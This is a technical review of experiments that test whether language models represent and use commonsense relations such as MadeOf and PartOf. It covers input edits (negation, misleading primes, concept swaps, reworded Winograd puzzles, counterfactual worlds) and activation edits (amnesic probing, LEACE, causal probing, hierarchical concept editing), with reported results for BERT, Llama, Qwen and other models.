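Suppose an edit changes both the probe's reading and the model's answer. This is what we would expect if the model uses the information the probe reads, but it isn't proof, even if it happens often. The probe's reading changed for 160 questions, or 80 percent. If those changes were unrelated to changes in the answers, we would expect both to change for 80 percent of the 140 questions with a new answer, which is 112. Both changed for 125, so the two tend to change together. But that could happen because some edits are clearer than others, and a clear edit is more likely to change both.

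When only the probe's reading changes, the hidden states reflect the new material, but the model still answers "melt". The model may not use the material for this question, or another cue may keep the answer the same. A change in the margin can show an influence too small to change the answer.

If the answer changes but the probe's reading doesn't, the model may be using information that the probe can't detect, or "iron" may have led to "rust" by association. The probe may also be placed too early in the sentence. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "candle" can't reflect the later words in "the candle is made of iron", so a probe there gives the same reading regardless of how the model uses the material. The probe has to be applied to a token at or after the end of the edit.

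If neither the probe's prediction nor the model's answer changes, the model may have ignored the word "iron". Asking it what the candle is made of would help check this. Alternatively, both may depend on the word "candle", which is the same in both versions. A probe trained mostly on ordinary candles could easily have learned to treat that word as a sign of wax.

The researcher should fill in the same table for the control edit, where nearly all the questions ought to fall in the bottom right cell. Klein's results show why this check matters as much for the probe as for the model. He trained probes to predict whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 percent of the time. He then tested them on *CEBaB* edits that changed only the opinion of the food. For Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically tied for the best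 accuracy, and the food edits moved their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between good and bad service. All the most accurate probes also responded strongly to edits of the service opinion, so testing those edits alone wouldn't have shown that the probes also responded to the food.

When Klein used training reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the most accurate probes moved by only 2 to 28 percent of the gap. A MadeOf probe could have a similar flaw if most of the wax objects in its training data were things people light. Changing "a candle" to "an unlit candle" might then lower its score for wax, even though the candle is still made of wax.

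## What have input edits shown about commonsense relations?

Few published experiments use the full design from the previous section, with a relation edit, a control edit and a measured margin. Most make one kind of change, such as adding "not" or swapping a concept, and count how often the model responds correctly. None of the main experiments focuses on MadeOf, so the candle sentences are only illustrations.

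### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negations to fill-in-the-blank queries for 2,996 ConceptNet facts and checked whether each model's first choice changed. A correct answer to the original query, such as "wax" for "A candle is made of ___", becomes wrong when the query is negated. BERT, however, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". The larger BERT kept the same first choice for 31 percent of the facts, and two versions of ELMo did so for 54 and 64 percent.

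The 31 percent isn't an error rate, because BERT's original answer was often wrong, and repeating a wrong answer in the negated sentence can make that sentence true. For example, if BERT completes "Candles are made of" with "wood", the same word correctly completes "Candles are not made of".

Kassner and Schütze suspect that models handle "not" badly because negated sentences are rare in training text, but their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity isn't the whole reason. They trained a BERT from scratch on artificial facts, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. For example, a thing described as "good" was also described as "not bad". The model correctly completed 90 percent of the sentences it had seen, but only 20 percent of new ones. When they trained it further to label sentences true or false, it labeled all the new ones correctly.

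Models from 2026 still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on facts, logic problems and pictures, counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, a model might still answer "Madrid". Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer to 40 percent of the negated questions, GPT-5.6 Luna to 52 percent and Llama 3.1 8B to 71 percent. Among the open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer. Questions like the one about Spain are odd, though, and a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake.

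In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts closer to commonsense relations, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". The models chose between two answers, one correct with the "not" and one correct without it. They chose correctly on 92 to 97 percent of the prompts without a negation and 45 to 58 percent of the prompts with a negation. Guessing would score 50 percent.

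Adding "not" moved the margin between the two answers in the right direction for 95 to 98 percent of the prompts, but about half the time the shift was too small to change the answer.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether a sentence expresses the same negation with "not" or with a prefix such as "un-".

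### A misleading word before the question

Kassner and Schütze also tried an edit that leaves the relation unchanged. They put a wrong answer, which they call a misprime, and a question mark in front of the query. When "Birds can ___" became "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT's answer changed from "fly" to "talk". The test used 146 ConceptNet queries that the larger BERT had answered correctly, so its accuracy before the edit was 100 percent.

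| Text placed before the query | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| A random word | 48% |
| The right answer to another query about the same relation | 40% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly | 17% |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 29% |

The random word serves as a control edit. Kassner and Schütze conclude from it that an extra word doesn't disrupt BERT's predictions unless the word is a plausible answer. That fits most of their questions about named people and places, where BERT lost 12 to 27 percentage points after a random word. On ConceptNet it lost 52. It lost 83 points there after the most misleading words, so only 31 of those points can be due to the words being misleading. The other 52 reflect how easily almost any added word changed BERT's commonsense answers.

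In one example from a reading test, BERT correctly completed "Isaac's chains are made out of ___" with "silver", but gave "iron" when the query began with "Iron?".

Later models are also more likely to predict words that already appear in the prompt, and *Llama See, Llama Do* found this even for random words. Nobody seems to have repeated the ConceptNet version of the test on recent models.

### Swapping one concept for another

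A model that has learned what robins can do should prefer "A robin can fly" to "A penguin can fly". Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, built 49,280 pairs like this from 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. They kept the property fixed and changed the concept, so a model was right if

log p(can fly | a robin) > log p(can fly | a penguin)

They then tested whether models apply a category's properties to a new member of it. The prompt introduces a "wug" as either a robin or a penguin, and the model should give "a wug can fly" a higher probability when the wug is a robin. In the hardest version, the prompt introduces two new animals, as in "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model must then give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". The table gives averages for 22 models on the animal pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

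| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known animals | 67.1% |
| One new animal | 68.9% |
| Two new animals, the right one mentioned last | 59.2% |
| Two new animals, the right one mentioned first | 47.2% |

A model could get the score in the second row by associating "robin" with "fly", without using inheritance. The tests with two animals remove that shortcut, as the question about a wax candle and an iron nail does.

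A model that always favored the animal mentioned last would score 100 percent in the third row and zero in the fourth, averaging 50. The models averaged 53.2 percent across those two rows, so there is very little sign that they connected each animal with its category. GPT-J, the largest model in the main test with 6 billion parameters, was right only about 24 percent of the time when the right animal came first, even on pairs where it was correct about the known animals. One prompt introduced a "fep" as a horse and then a "wug" as a dog. GPT-J gave "has hooves" a probability 1.7 times as high for the wug as for the fep, although it had been correct about the horse when the prompt contained no dog.

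On a smaller sample, the largest GPT-3 model was right about 91 percent of the time with one new animal, but did worse than chance when there were two new animals and the right one came first. Two GPT-3.5 models were no better overall.

Similar concepts were harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. When the wrong concept was a random one, such as a bottle in place of a bear for "can breathe", even the weakest model was right 71 percent of the time. When the two concepts were similar, the best model reached only 76 percent. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B across 17 languages. The model could easily tell that a toaster rather than a wren is used for heating food, but did less well when the choice was between a toaster and a coffee maker. Probes showed a similar pattern, so the gap between a model's hidden states and its output seems small on this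 test.

Worked examples can reduce the trouble that models have with two new animals. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) retested this problem on 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Without examples, most models still averaged close to 50 percent over the two orders. After up to six worked examples about other animals, many did about as well with new animals as with known ones.

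When Misra and colleagues instead asked which of the two animals had the property, several models went back to choosing by position. If the right animal had come first in all the examples, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B tended to pick the first one in the test question too. Four models trained to follow instructions, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, stayed above chance with both wordings. One of these, a version of OLMo, leaned toward the first animal even when the right one had always come second in the examples.

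COMPS is still used to test models trained on small amounts of text, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). No one seems to have published a repeat of the two-animal test on a large model from 2025 or 2026.

### Rewording pronoun puzzles

In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" refers to the son. Changing "heavy" to "weak" makes "he" refer to the man. The Winograd Schema Challenge is made up of puzzles like this, and its designers tried to choose ones that a program couldn't solve by counting which words occur together.

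In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) reworded 285 of these sentences in seven ways, keeping the deciding word each time. They changed the tense, changed the number of people, changed their gender, replaced names or swapped nouns for synonyms, put the sentence in the passive, added an adverb, or added a relative clause. None of these changes affects the right answer, so all seven are control edits. Three people also answered each puzzle, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would score 50 percent.

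| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after rewording | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62% | 60% | 81% |
| XLNet | 65% | 62% | 75% |
| RoBERTa | 70% | 64% | 79% |
| RoBERTa trained on about 40,000 similar puzzles | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Word-association baseline | 54% | 54% | 96% |
| People | 98% | 94% | 94% |

Rewording lowered people's accuracy by about 4 points, similar to the loss for the first three models. But those models changed 19 to 25 percent of their answers, compared with 6 percent for people. A model that is often wrong can change many answers without losing much accuracy, because some of the changes correct mistakes. People and the models were also sensitive to different edits. People changed about 9 percent of their answers when the sentence became passive or gained a relative clause, while the three models changed about 30 percent when the sentence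 used other names or synonyms.

Stability alone is weak evidence of understanding. The most stable method in the table picks the person or thing more strongly associated with the deciding words, and it is right barely more than half the time.

The original pairs serve as the relation edit, since switching the deciding word switches the right answer. BERT often failed to respond to it. The probability BERT gave a candidate when that candidate was right correlated strongly (0.75) with the probability it gave the same candidate when the deciding word made it wrong. In one pair, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, either because "she" has good luck or because "she" wears a red turban. BERT strongly favored Alice both times, although Jade is the one wearing the turban.

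By 2020, a version of RoBERTa trained on similar puzzles gave answers that were as stable as people's when the puzzles were reworded, though less accurate. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether this counts as better reasoning, since people do well without such practice. The scores of models without this training are poor evidence of how a current model would respond to these rewordings.

### Reversing part and whole

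The part-whole relation holds in only one direction, so if a wheel is part of a car, the car can't be part of the wheel. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) used this property to test Llama 2 7B, its chat version and GPT-4. They took pairs such as wheel and car from ConceptNet and from lists of features that people had written for everyday objects.

They first asked the models direct questions, such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?", and had them judge the matching statements true or false. Whenever a model was right, they asked again with the part and the whole reversed, and counted the pair as correct only if the model was right both times. The reversal is essential because the right answer to every original question is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the first step and zero overall.

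All three models did well on the original versions, except the chat model when it judged statements. With the reversed versions included, GPT-4 passed on 69 percent of the ConceptNet pairs when asked questions and 66 percent when judging statements. Both Llama models did far worse. All three models did better on the pairs from people's feature lists, perhaps because ConceptNet includes more technical and unusual parts.

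The chat model and GPT-4 were much better at listing parts. GPT-4 listed 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and 97.5 percent of those the researchers checked were correct. The chat model's list was 92.9 percent correct. Mistakes included naming Hagia Sophia as a part of a temple. But when the researchers turned these lists into questions, GPT-4 passed on only 81 percent of its own pairs, and when they used statements instead, it passed on 75 percent. The chat model failed on most of its own pairs.

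In the second method, the researchers compared the probability that each Llama model gave to a sentence such as "The wheel is a part of the car" with the probability of the reversed sentence, without asking the model any questions. The correct order was more likely for about 75 percent of pairs. The baseline, which used unrelated objects such as a zebra and a table, was close to 50 percent.

Word frequency can't explain this result, because both orders contain the same words. But a model could pass this test, as a probe could with reversed pairs, by learning only that "wheel" usually names a part and "car" a whole. The baseline doesn't rule out this shortcut, because a zebra and a table are both wholes. A harder test would compare "The wheel is a part of the car" with "The wheel is a part of the bird".

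The third method looks for the relation in the two Llama models' vocabulary vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. If p is the vector for a part and w the vector for its whole, the average difference over n pairs gives a direction for "part of":

d = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − wᵢ)

The researchers measured how well each pair lined up with this direction by computing d · (p − w), leaving that pair out of the average. The result averaged about zero for random pairs. It was above zero for 69 to 73 percent of the true pairs from the two sources, but only 10 to 14 percent of the true pairs scored higher than every random pair.

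Proietti and Lenci then computed separate directions for parts of birds, mammals, vehicles and buildings. Pairs had average alignment scores of 32 to 44 with their own group's direction and −2 to 9 with the others. They conclude that the vectors represent something like "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle" but no general relation. However, some of the agreement within groups probably comes from repeated words. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the differences subtract the same vector.

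Even a stronger result would not have shown that the models match parts with their wholes, because the score d · (p − w) is additive and so can't pair wheels with cars and wings with birds. The vocabulary vectors also don't depend on the sentence. A model may combine "wheel" and "car" correctly in its middle layers even if the relation is hard to find in these vectors.

On all three methods, at least some models performed above chance, but there were also many failures. Proietti and Lenci therefore call the competence partial, or "quasi-semantic". The models name parts accurately but don't reliably get the direction of the relation right. The size of this gap depends on the method. When the researchers compared probabilities, the Llama models preferred the correct order for three-quarters of pairs, but they answered far fewer pairs of questions correctly. The low question scores must therefore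 be due partly to how the models handle questions.

Only the Llama models, which date from 2023, went through all three tests. Cao and colleagues' probe of the newer Llama 3.1 8B also did poorly on direction, but it measured hidden states rather than answers. Current models might do much better on the reversed questions, but it would take a new test to find out.

### Invented worlds

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) changed a relation by introducing a hypothetical. One prompt begins "If cats were vegetarians" and ends "Families would feed cats with ___". The model should give "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish". For comparison, a second prompt states that cats are carnivores, and a third gives no background.

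The obvious shortcut is to treat "cabbages" as more likely whenever "vegetarians" appears. To check for this, the researchers kept the same opening but began the final sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer again. In the candle example, the prompt might say "If candles were made of iron" and then ask what happens to candles in reality, so a model that answers "rust" is relying on the word "iron".

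The table shows how often five models preferred the word that fits the invented world, such as "cabbages", over 10,720 computer-generated items.

| Model | No background | Real-world background | Invented world | Invented world, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32% | 30% | 54% | 52% |
| BERT | 35% | 14% | 34% | 39% |
| RoBERTa | 47% | 27% | 61% | 57% |
| MPNet | 37% | 16% | 67% | 58% |
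| GPT-3 | 15% | 3% | 71% | 28% |

Every model chose "cabbages" more often in the invented world than with the real-world background, so in that sense they could all override what they had learned. But the words "In reality" made little difference for four of them. RoBERTa's rate of choosing "cabbages", for instance, fell only from 61 to 57 percent, which suggests that its choices depended mostly on the word "vegetarians".

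GPT-3 was the exception, falling from 71 to 28 percent. But 28 percent is still nearly twice its rate with no background, so the word had some influence. On a smaller set of sentences from psychology experiments, GPT-3 fell only from 69 to 56 percent.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced "cats" with "pets", so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about cats. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so a model should prefer "fish" in a later sentence that starts with "In fact". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should prefer "cabbages". On the large set, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 48 percent of the time after "if" and 32 percent after "because". The difference was at most 9 percentage points for the other models, and zero for BERT.

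Models also followed the invented world better when they initially had a stronger preference for the real-world answer. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's training text probably includes more about familiar facts, including counterfactual sentences about them.

In 2026, Ding and Zhang found that newer models also did badly on yes-or-no questions that came with evidence against common sense. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral 3, on a simpler conflict. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, models gave the remembered answer 24 percent of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, although small models had never learned some of the facts.

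Whether the models answered from the prompt or from memory depended heavily on the question's wording and the surrounding text. Rewording the question alone shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 80 or 95 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the statement from 29 to 93 percent, while similar padding lowered the rate by up to 39 points in the Ministral family. The effect of an edit that tells a model what a candle is made of could be just as sensitive to the text around it.

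A model can also follow the false statement about Poland by copying "London" from the prompt. The cat sentences are a harder test, because "cabbages" isn't in the prompt and the model has to link it to "vegetarians". Neither of the 2026 studies repeats the "In reality" check, so they don't show whether newer models still follow the cue word.

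## What do edits to a model's internal states add?

An input edit can affect every hidden state computed after the new word, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the state that a probe reads. An activation edit doesn't change the text. The researcher pauses the model at one layer, changes the hidden state at "candle", and then runs the later layers. Any change in the answer must come from that edit.

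Ding and Zhang edited only the last layer, and Diera and Scherp measured only how removing features affected their probe. Other researchers have edited earlier layers as well and measured how the edits affected the model's own predictions.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property from its hidden states should make it do worse at that task. They tested this on BERT's word predictions, using six properties such as part of speech.

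The removal starts with a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, the probe reads the hidden state h along a direction w, and the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h′ is zero for every example, so the probe gives the same output for every word. One round is rarely enough, because another direction may carry the same information. The researcher trains a new probe on the changed states, projects out its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with more than two classes, each round removes one direction per class.

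Removing hundreds of directions would damage almost any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more harm than removing the random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
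|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the probed information was within 0.1 of zero. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information later on.

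The correlation is weak support for this because it rests on six properties, and raw accuracy overstates how well a probe does when one label dominates. The probe for names was the most accurate of the six, but it beat always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy rises to about 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could detect them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them did not lower word accuracy.

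That result applies to the last layer, with the words visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word and removed information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's predictions did get worse. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers and no longer need them by the last one.

The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret for a different reason. Each hidden state in this BERT model has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. When the words were masked, the procedure required removing 820 directions, more than the state has, and removing directions at random did exactly as much damage.

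As a second control, the researchers gave BERT the correct label for the removed property and retrained its output layer. This should restore the predictions if the edit removed only that property. Word accuracy rose to at least 93 percent for every property except grammatical role, where it reached 74 percent. Part of the gain probably came from the retraining itself, which also improved an unedited BERT by 3 or 4 points.

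### Damage to other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe rarely learns the direction of the property alone. Training favors a probe that separates the classes by a wide margin. If another feature correlates with the property in the hardest cases, using it widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained this way will give that feature some weight, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

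Suppose that a hidden state has just two numbers, one for material (1 for wax, −1 for steel) and one for whether the object gives light. Most of the wax objects in the probe's training data are candles, so the probe for wax learns the slanted direction w = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Projecting it out gives:

| Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wax candle | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Wax crayon | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |
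| Steel torch | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) |
| Steel nail | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) |

The removal has failed for the crayon, which keeps most of its first number. It has also damaged the second number. A model that uses only the second number to decide whether something gives light used to treat the candle and the torch alike, but now scores them 0.16 and 1.12. Its output depends on the material only because of the edit. A second round would reduce all four objects to (0, 0).

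Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in trained classifiers. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed the concept with repeated probes. The removal should not have affected accuracy. But on a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, removing information about words like "never" reduced accuracy to chance whenever those words were correlated with the right answer in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, removing the author's gender or race brought accuracy below 60 percent. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

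Comparing with random directions doesn't solve this problem, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the correlated feature. Balancing the data should help more. The data for a wax probe would need as many wax objects that don't give light as candles, and as many torches as nails. The problem may also be smaller for word prediction than for these classifiers, since predicting a word draws on far more information than predicting a yes-or-no label.

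### Removing less

Later methods try to do less damage. *LEACE* (2023) starts from a proof about when a linear probe can learn anything. If the average hidden state is the same for every class, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the hidden state. The reverse also holds. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and *LEACE* gives the edit that does so with the smallest average change:

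r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − E[h])

Here E[h] is the average hidden state, and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that varies with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, the edit removes a single direction.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table shows the percentage of words BERT still predicted correctly. The starting accuracy was again 94 percent.

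| Property | Repeated probes | Same number at random | LEACE | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 9% | 5% | 87% | 94% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 15% | 5% | 71% | 94% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73% | 90% | 90% | 94% |

In the first two rows, removing the directions found by repeated probes did less harm than removing random ones, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses the information. LEACE removed only 41 and 45 directions, instead of more than 760, and a probe trained afterward did only slightly better than always guessing the most common label. This removal did clearly more harm than random removal. A simpler method, which projects out the differences between class averages, gave similar results. BERT's final predictions therefore seem to depend on part of speech, but removing it lowered performance by about 23 points with the finer set of tags, compared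 with 82 points in the original experiment.

LEACE still can't separate a property from others that correlate with it. If wax objects in the data usually give light, the two groups also differ in their average for giving light, and the edit removes part of that difference too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the hidden states and a task label unchanged. This protects a task that overlaps only partly with the property. The method can't work for the deck question if every wax object melts and every iron one rusts, because the two labels are then the same and the edit would have to remove and preserve the same information.

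Even when the two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still rank them, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Suppose that nine in ten wax objects score 1 and the rest score −9, while every steel object scores 0. Both groups average zero, but a randomly chosen wax object outscores a steel one 90 percent of the time. Later layers, which are not linear, could use this pattern.

### Replacing a property instead of removing it

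Every object a model reads about is made of something, so removing the material information from its representation of a candle gives the later layers an unusual input. Replacing wax with iron in that representation avoids this problem.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to measure how completely the edit had changed that property and how well it had preserved the other noun's number. They trained these probes on data where the two nouns varied independently, so neither noun's number gave a clue to the other's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two measurements,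 so an edit that changes nothing can't score well.

Replacing information worked better than removing it at every layer, but no method was reliable at all layers. The more reliable edits had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. This suggests that some earlier work found weak effects because its edits were poor, not because the model didn't use the information.

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) designed a test of this kind for 14 ConceptNet relations in BERT and RoBERTa. They trained a probe to recognize a relation, then adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output changed, a method that works even when the probe is nonlinear. For "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", editing the representation of IsA should change the answer, while editing any of the other 13 relations should not. Because the edit changes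 which relation the hidden state expresses, it tests whether the model uses the kind of relation the prompt asks about, not whether it uses a particular fact about lasers.

### Moving Tokyo to another country

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) measured both decoding and editing for relations similar to PartOf and IsA. The triples link a child to its parent, such as Tokyo to Japan or dolphin to Cetacea, the order that includes whales. They cover five domains: locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms.

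For each kind of link, they fitted a linear map from the child's hidden state at one layer to the parent's hidden state at a later layer:

parent ≈ W · child + b

They estimated the map from eight examples, by calculating how small changes in the child's state would affect the parent's. Running it backward from "Japan" gives a direction, v_Japan, that marks things belonging to Japan. To decode a parent, they chose the one whose direction had the largest v · h. To edit, they subtracted one parent's direction from the child's state and added another's at every layer:

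h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_China − v_Japan)

The constant β was about 0.1, so each edit was small compared with the hidden state. An edit succeeded if the model then gave "China" a higher probability than "Japan". The researchers fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

Averaged over the five domains, Llama 3.1 8B had a decoding accuracy of 0.75 and an editing success rate of 0.56. With directions from an ordinary linear classifier, decoding accuracy was 0.55 and editing success was 0.35. The next table gives decoding accuracy first and editing success second, using only test items shared by all four models.

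| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

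Decoding is good nearly everywhere, but editing varies widely. The gap is largest for Qwen3 14B on organisms, at 0.80 against 0.12.

As a control for each score, Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents among the test items. Decoding accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84 to below 0.02 on all four models. Much of this drop was guaranteed because every shuffled label was wrong, so a method that finds the right parent 75 percent of the time could match the shuffled label at most 25 percent of the time. The control still confirms that the method picks out individual parents and doesn't just tell countries from cities.

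Replacing each edit with a random one of the same length cut success on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.56 to 0.0014, so the size of the edit doesn't explain its effect. The original edits also had a side effect, making 21 percent of Llama's correct answers wrong on items whose right answer was neither the old parent nor the new one.

The criterion for success is also fairly lenient, since the model only has to rank "China" above "Japan". In a separate test with several parents to choose from, the model ranked the new one first in 31 percent of cases after editing, up from 1 percent before.

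An edit like this could work just by making the word "China" more likely. To check, the researchers changed only the direct parent and then asked the model about higher levels. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Raising only the probability of "Morocco" wouldn't do that. For edits that should change all three levels, the success rates on locations were 0.30 for the country, 0.56 for the region and 0.63 for the continent. So in at least 33% of cases, the continent changed although the country didn't. The edit seems to push the city toward another part of the world rather than lead the model to work out the continent from the new country.

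This also helps to explain the low score for Qwen3 14B. On a smaller set of organisms, editing succeeded 82 percent of the time when the new parent belonged to the same larger group, such as another order of mammals. When the new parent belonged to a different larger group, editing succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the model's answer about the larger group changed in 80 percent of cases. The score of 0.12 therefore doesn't mean that edits have no effect on this model.

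The form of the question also matters. The main scores come from multiple-choice prompts. With plain sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", editing success on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.80, and decoding accuracy was almost unchanged at 0.79.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to candles, because most of the data concern named entities like Tokyo and Toyota, and only the organisms come close to everyday concepts. The researchers also kept only items that the model had already answered correctly, which removed more than half of the most specific research topics for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores therefore can't show why a model gets some relations wrong.

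### Directions that appear early in training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found an even wider gap between what probes can read and what edits can change in models partway through training. The study tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. From the earliest point, step 1,000, probes separated the two answers almost perfectly in every model. But adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no detectable effect on the models' answer scores in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it shifted the scores in the wrong direction.

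The early results are unsurprising because the larger models were close to guessing, so there was little reliance to detect. The later results are more informative because the 12-billion-parameter model answered well by the end, yet the edit still had no measurable effect. But the tasks compared answer formats, not commonsense relations, and the measurements were noisy. The edit's largest effect in any model was smaller than the typical effect of a random edit in the two biggest models.

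### Why an edit may change nothing

An edit can fail because the model keeps the same information in two places. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a hidden state made of two identical copies, h = (a, a). Suppose the model uses the first copy and a probe learns the second. Changing the second copy from "wax" to "iron" will change the probe's output but not the model's answer. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the material.

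Tucker and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. They estimated how much information its hidden states carry about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The first half of the numbers in each hidden state carried 2.2 units, the second half 2.6, and both together only 2.7, so most of the information was duplicated across the two halves.

Their remedy is to switch off a random part of the probe's input at each training step, so that the probe can't depend on a single copy. They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The gap needs "was" if he saw only the girl, and "were" if he saw that the girl and the dog were both tall. Using an ordinary depth probe to edit BERT's hidden states toward one reading had little or no effect on its choice, but using the new kind of probe had a much larger effect. Edits with the new probes also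 gave evidence that some versions of BERT with further training use the probed information, where the older method had found none. However, an edit that covers more of the hidden state is more likely to damage something else, so the larger effect still needs a control.

Repeated removal deals with this problem, because the next probe will find the second copy if it is linearly readable. But later layers can restore what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the edit. The information must have survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, or at tokens from which later layers could recover it.

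An edit may also fail because it is applied in too late a layer. Sakata and colleagues' directions for Llama 3.1 8B came from layer 12. Applying them only in layers 1 to 10 succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for layers 12 to 21. By layer 12, the model has probably already copied the relevant information from "Tokyo" to later tokens, where it computes the answer. A probe can still read the country at "Tokyo" because the information remains there.

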